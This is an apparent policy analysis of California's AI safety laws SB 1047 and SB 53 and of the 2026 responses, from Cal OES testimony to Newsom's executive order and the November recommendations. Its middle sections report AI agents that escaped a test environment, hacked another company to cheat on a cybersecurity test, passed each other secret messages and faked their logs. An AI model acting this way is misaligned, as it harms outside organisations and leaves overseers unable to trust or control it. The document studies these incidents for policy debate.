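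The critics' charge is fair for the parts of the bill that would have let outsiders check developers' claims, but too strong for the bill as a whole. The final bill dropped the audits, made assessments of internal use confidential, and protected fewer insiders who speak up. Large developers must still publish their safety frameworks and face fines if they do not follow them, and California had no such rule before 2026. Woodside's argument is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it is also a reason to keep the audits, which would have produced evidence too.

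### The signing

The bill reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), included written statements from Newsom and Wiener but no mention of a ceremony or joint appearance.

Newsom presented the law mainly as an achievement for California. He said it proved that the state could protect communities while the AI industry continued to thrive, and that SB 53 "strikes that balance". In a separate signing message quoted by the Public Press, he wrote that California was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". This was consistent with his position in 2024, when he accepted that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

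Wiener also spoke of balancing innovation and safety, but said more about how the law came about. He thanked Newsom for setting up the working group, for "working with us to refine the legislation" and for signing it. A year earlier, he had complained that the governor's office gave him no input while he could still use it. His thanks are the clearest public confirmation that Newsom's administration helped shape the final text, though he did not say which parts.

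Neither man mentioned SB 1047 or the veto in the announcement. It traced the law to a report Newsom had requested, but left out that he had requested it when he vetoed Wiener's earlier bill. Wiener's press release two weeks before had made that connection. The omission suited both men, since Newsom could present the law as the product of his own initiative and Wiener had no reason to reopen the quarrel with the governor who was signing his bill.

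The working group's three leaders were more careful about how closely the law followed their advice. In a joint statement, they said the law "moves us towards" transparency and the principle of "trust but verify".

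## Did the compromise cover the AI incidents of 2026, and what did each man say?

On 9 February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener told a conference in Washington that it would be a good national standard for Congress to adopt, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought it was too soon to judge how well the law worked. He also predicted that third-party audits, which the legislature had cut from the bill, could return under California's next governor.

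In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and no human had directed them to do this, according to Wright (2026) in *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*.

On 10 August, legislators held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 did not cover those cases either, according to the same article.

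### What each bill counted as an incident

SB 1047 would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident", while SB 53 requires them to report a "critical safety incident". The final texts define the two terms quite differently.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| General condition | The event must demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm | None; each category has its own condition |
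| A model acting on its own | It acts autonomously, other than at a user's request | Its developer loses control of it, causing death or bodily injury |
| Model weights | Theft, unauthorised access, accidental release or escape | Unauthorised access, changes or theft, if death or bodily injury results |
| Failed safeguards | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | No separate category |
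| Deception | No separate category | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk; tests designed to produce this behaviour do not count |
| Actual harm | Unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Until September 2025, SB 53 would have required developers to report any theft of their weights. The rewrite that month limited this requirement to thefts that result in death or injury. If a foreign government steals a developer's best model and no one is hurt, the developer may therefore not have to tell the state.

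That change didn't affect the Hugging Face case, because nobody reported that OpenAI's own weights had been stolen. But it illustrates how SB 1047 would have required reports of events that made a disaster more likely, while most of SB 53's categories apply only after someone has been harmed.

### Did the attack meet either definition?

Cal OES's position was well supported for three of SB 53's four categories. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the categories for loss of control and stolen weights both require a death or injury, and nobody reported one. There was also no sign of harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

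The deception category is harder to rule out. METR, an AI research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The attack happened during a cybersecurity test, but SB 53 excludes only tests designed to produce deception. OpenAI's duty to report therefore depended on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

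Reasonable officials could disagree about that. The agents caused no catastrophe, but they hid their activity and attacked another company, which is some evidence that a more capable model could do much worse. Snow testified before late August, when METR and a second group, Redwood Research, published their report. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. That is true, but it does not explain why the deception category did not apply.

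Wiener believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Two of the bill's categories do fit, because the agents acted autonomously in a way no user had requested and OpenAI's controls failed. The categories for escaped weights and unauthorised use to cause critical harm fit less well.

It is less certain that the attack met the general condition, which also required it to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a disastrous cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without increasing it, and that Hugging Face was not critical infrastructure.

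Wiener has the better argument. A serious accident was more likely while the agents had internet access and were attacking other systems than when they were confined to a test, and SB 1047 did not require the critical harm to have happened. His claim is probably right about reporting, but a court could have read the condition more narrowly.

This analysis assumes that OpenAI's experimental models were large enough for both bills to cover, which is likely.

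### What would SB 1047 have changed?

Under SB 1047, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the incident or having good reason to believe one had occurred. According to Mission Local, the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before it disclosed the attack. The state might therefore have heard about the attack much earlier, depending on what OpenAI understood in May.

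The public might not have heard about incidents reported under SB 53, because the law exempts those reports from California's public-records law, according to the bill text republished by the law firm Sidley. The reporting duty mainly helps officials who can act on the reports.

An audit under SB 1047 might have revealed more, because the auditors would have had access to unredacted documents, although OpenAI's first audit might not have been finished by the summer. METR and Redwood worked within limits that OpenAI set. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

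Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the report was good but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". SB 1047 would have required an auditor to check whether the company was following its own safety protocol. This audit is probably the largest difference the vetoed bill would have made.

There is much less reason to think that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill required developers to assess a model's dangers before using it, but not if they were using it only for training or reasonable evaluation, as OpenAI was. At that stage, OpenAI would still have had to secure the model and be able to shut it down. But a kill switch helps only if someone notices the problem and decides to use it, and Calvin complained that OpenAI had carried on as usual despite "red flags".

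Calvin argued that SB 1047 would have required companies to do more to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that the bill would have kept the agents inside the test. Wiener said only that the bill would have covered the incident.

SB 53 was still relevant because it requires a large developer's safety framework to address catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, including models that get around oversight. But without audits, the state has no regular way to find out whether a developer follows its framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

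### How did the two sides respond?

Wiener treated the summer's events as proof that he was right in 2024. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local in September. He recalled that opponents had called his side "doomers" and dismissed the risks as science fiction. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote that state's AI safety bill, also called Newsom's veto a mistake.

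Wiener's criticism is fair as applied to those who said such risks were imaginary. It is less fair to Newsom, who wrote in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. The two men disagreed about which law to pass, and the attack supports Wiener's case for audits and incident reports more than his bill as a whole.

Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom, said the question about the veto ignored the later law, SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true, because SB 53 requires yearly advice from the Department of Technology on which models and developers to cover, but not on what counts as an incident. The legislature can change that definition, as it can any law.

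Gallegos also did not address what California had lost by waiting. Even if the legislature strengthened SB 53 quickly, the new rules would come after the incidents they were meant to cover.

Most of the eight members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna argued that federal regulation was better. He called for an AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. He blamed that method for the OpenAI incident.

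Khanna had reason to prefer a federal law, which would cover developers wherever they were based. But Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law two years after he helped persuade Newsom that a state bill was the wrong approach. Congress could also have replaced or built on SB 1047 later.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposal covered conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition does not require any deaths and would include the Hugging Face attack, but it is narrower than SB 1047's because it leaves out dangerous behaviour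 that stays inside the developer's own systems.

### Newsom's executive order

Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). It cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, as well as agents that had defeated security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

The first part of the order was meant to speed up two oversight laws Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that check AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The order told the Government Operations Agency to publish the application rules for the verification bodies by 1 May 2027 and to complete its first tasks on auditors by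 1 December 2027, both after Newsom leaves office.

Neither law requires a company to use these bodies, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), carried by Lost Coast Outpost. But the laws help build the auditing industry that SB 53's planned audits would have needed.

The second part asked the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November on whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

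- placing independent verifiers inside large frontier developers to carry out regular audits;
- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a kill switch, which a verifier would keep testing;
- adding loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones, to the events that developers must report.

The order imposed none of these duties on developers. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits, a kill switch and wider incident reports, and two years later he asked whether the state should require them. Two of his questions went further than the bill, which would not have required auditors based inside companies or continuous outside checks of the kill switch.

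Newsom could reasonably say that the evidence had changed, since he had asked for more of it in 2024. But his order focused on "large frontier developers", and he had objected to SB 1047 partly because it singled out the largest models. The order's account of California's record included the 2024 working group and SB 53 but not the veto.

CalMatters included no reaction from Wiener in its story about the order. He spoke to Mission Local before Newsom issued the order, so his remarks there cover the veto but not the order. He still supported audits and a kill switch after the November election.

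### The November recommendations

Newsom named four advisers on 23 September: the former White House officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson, and the professors Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Rob Reich of Stanford (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). None had led the 2024 working group.

The agency delivered its recommendations, and Newsom's office published them on 18 November, two days after they were due to reach him, with a summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), another CalMatters story, gave more details. The table compares the main proposals with the bill Newsom had vetoed.

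| Subject | SB 1047 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut their models down | Developers must demonstrate this ability; the state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | Mandatory independent testing during training, development and release; the state would license auditors and consider assigning them |
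| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | A wider range of incidents, with critical ones reported within 48 hours |
| Safety standards | Developers write their own protocols | The state sets minimum standards |
| AI that develops AI | No specific limit | The state could cap it, and developers would disclose the computing power they use for it |

The proposal to assign auditors responds to a weakness in SB 1047. A company that chooses its auditor can favour one that is easy to work with. Rif Saurous of METR told a State Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

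The agency also recommended whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, which would restore and extend what the legislature had cut in September 2025. It suggested paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors.

People who had shaped the original compromise also thought SB 53 needed more work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, called the law "a critical first step" and warned that California would need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reached the government. Singer had been one of the two lead writers of the working-group report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its three co-leads, contributed to *Trust but Verify*. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which welcomed the November recommendations' attention to independent evaluation.

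The recommendations are not law. Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed (Wolffe, 2026, *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). He wanted a special session so that the bills could take effect immediately, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably make that decision. Becerra called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law.

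Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's U.S. House seat in November and said he supported federal rules on testing, audits and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reported that on 3 December he also called for a federal regulator, a cap on the computing power used for AI research and training, and a block on AI that improves itself until strong safeguards exist.
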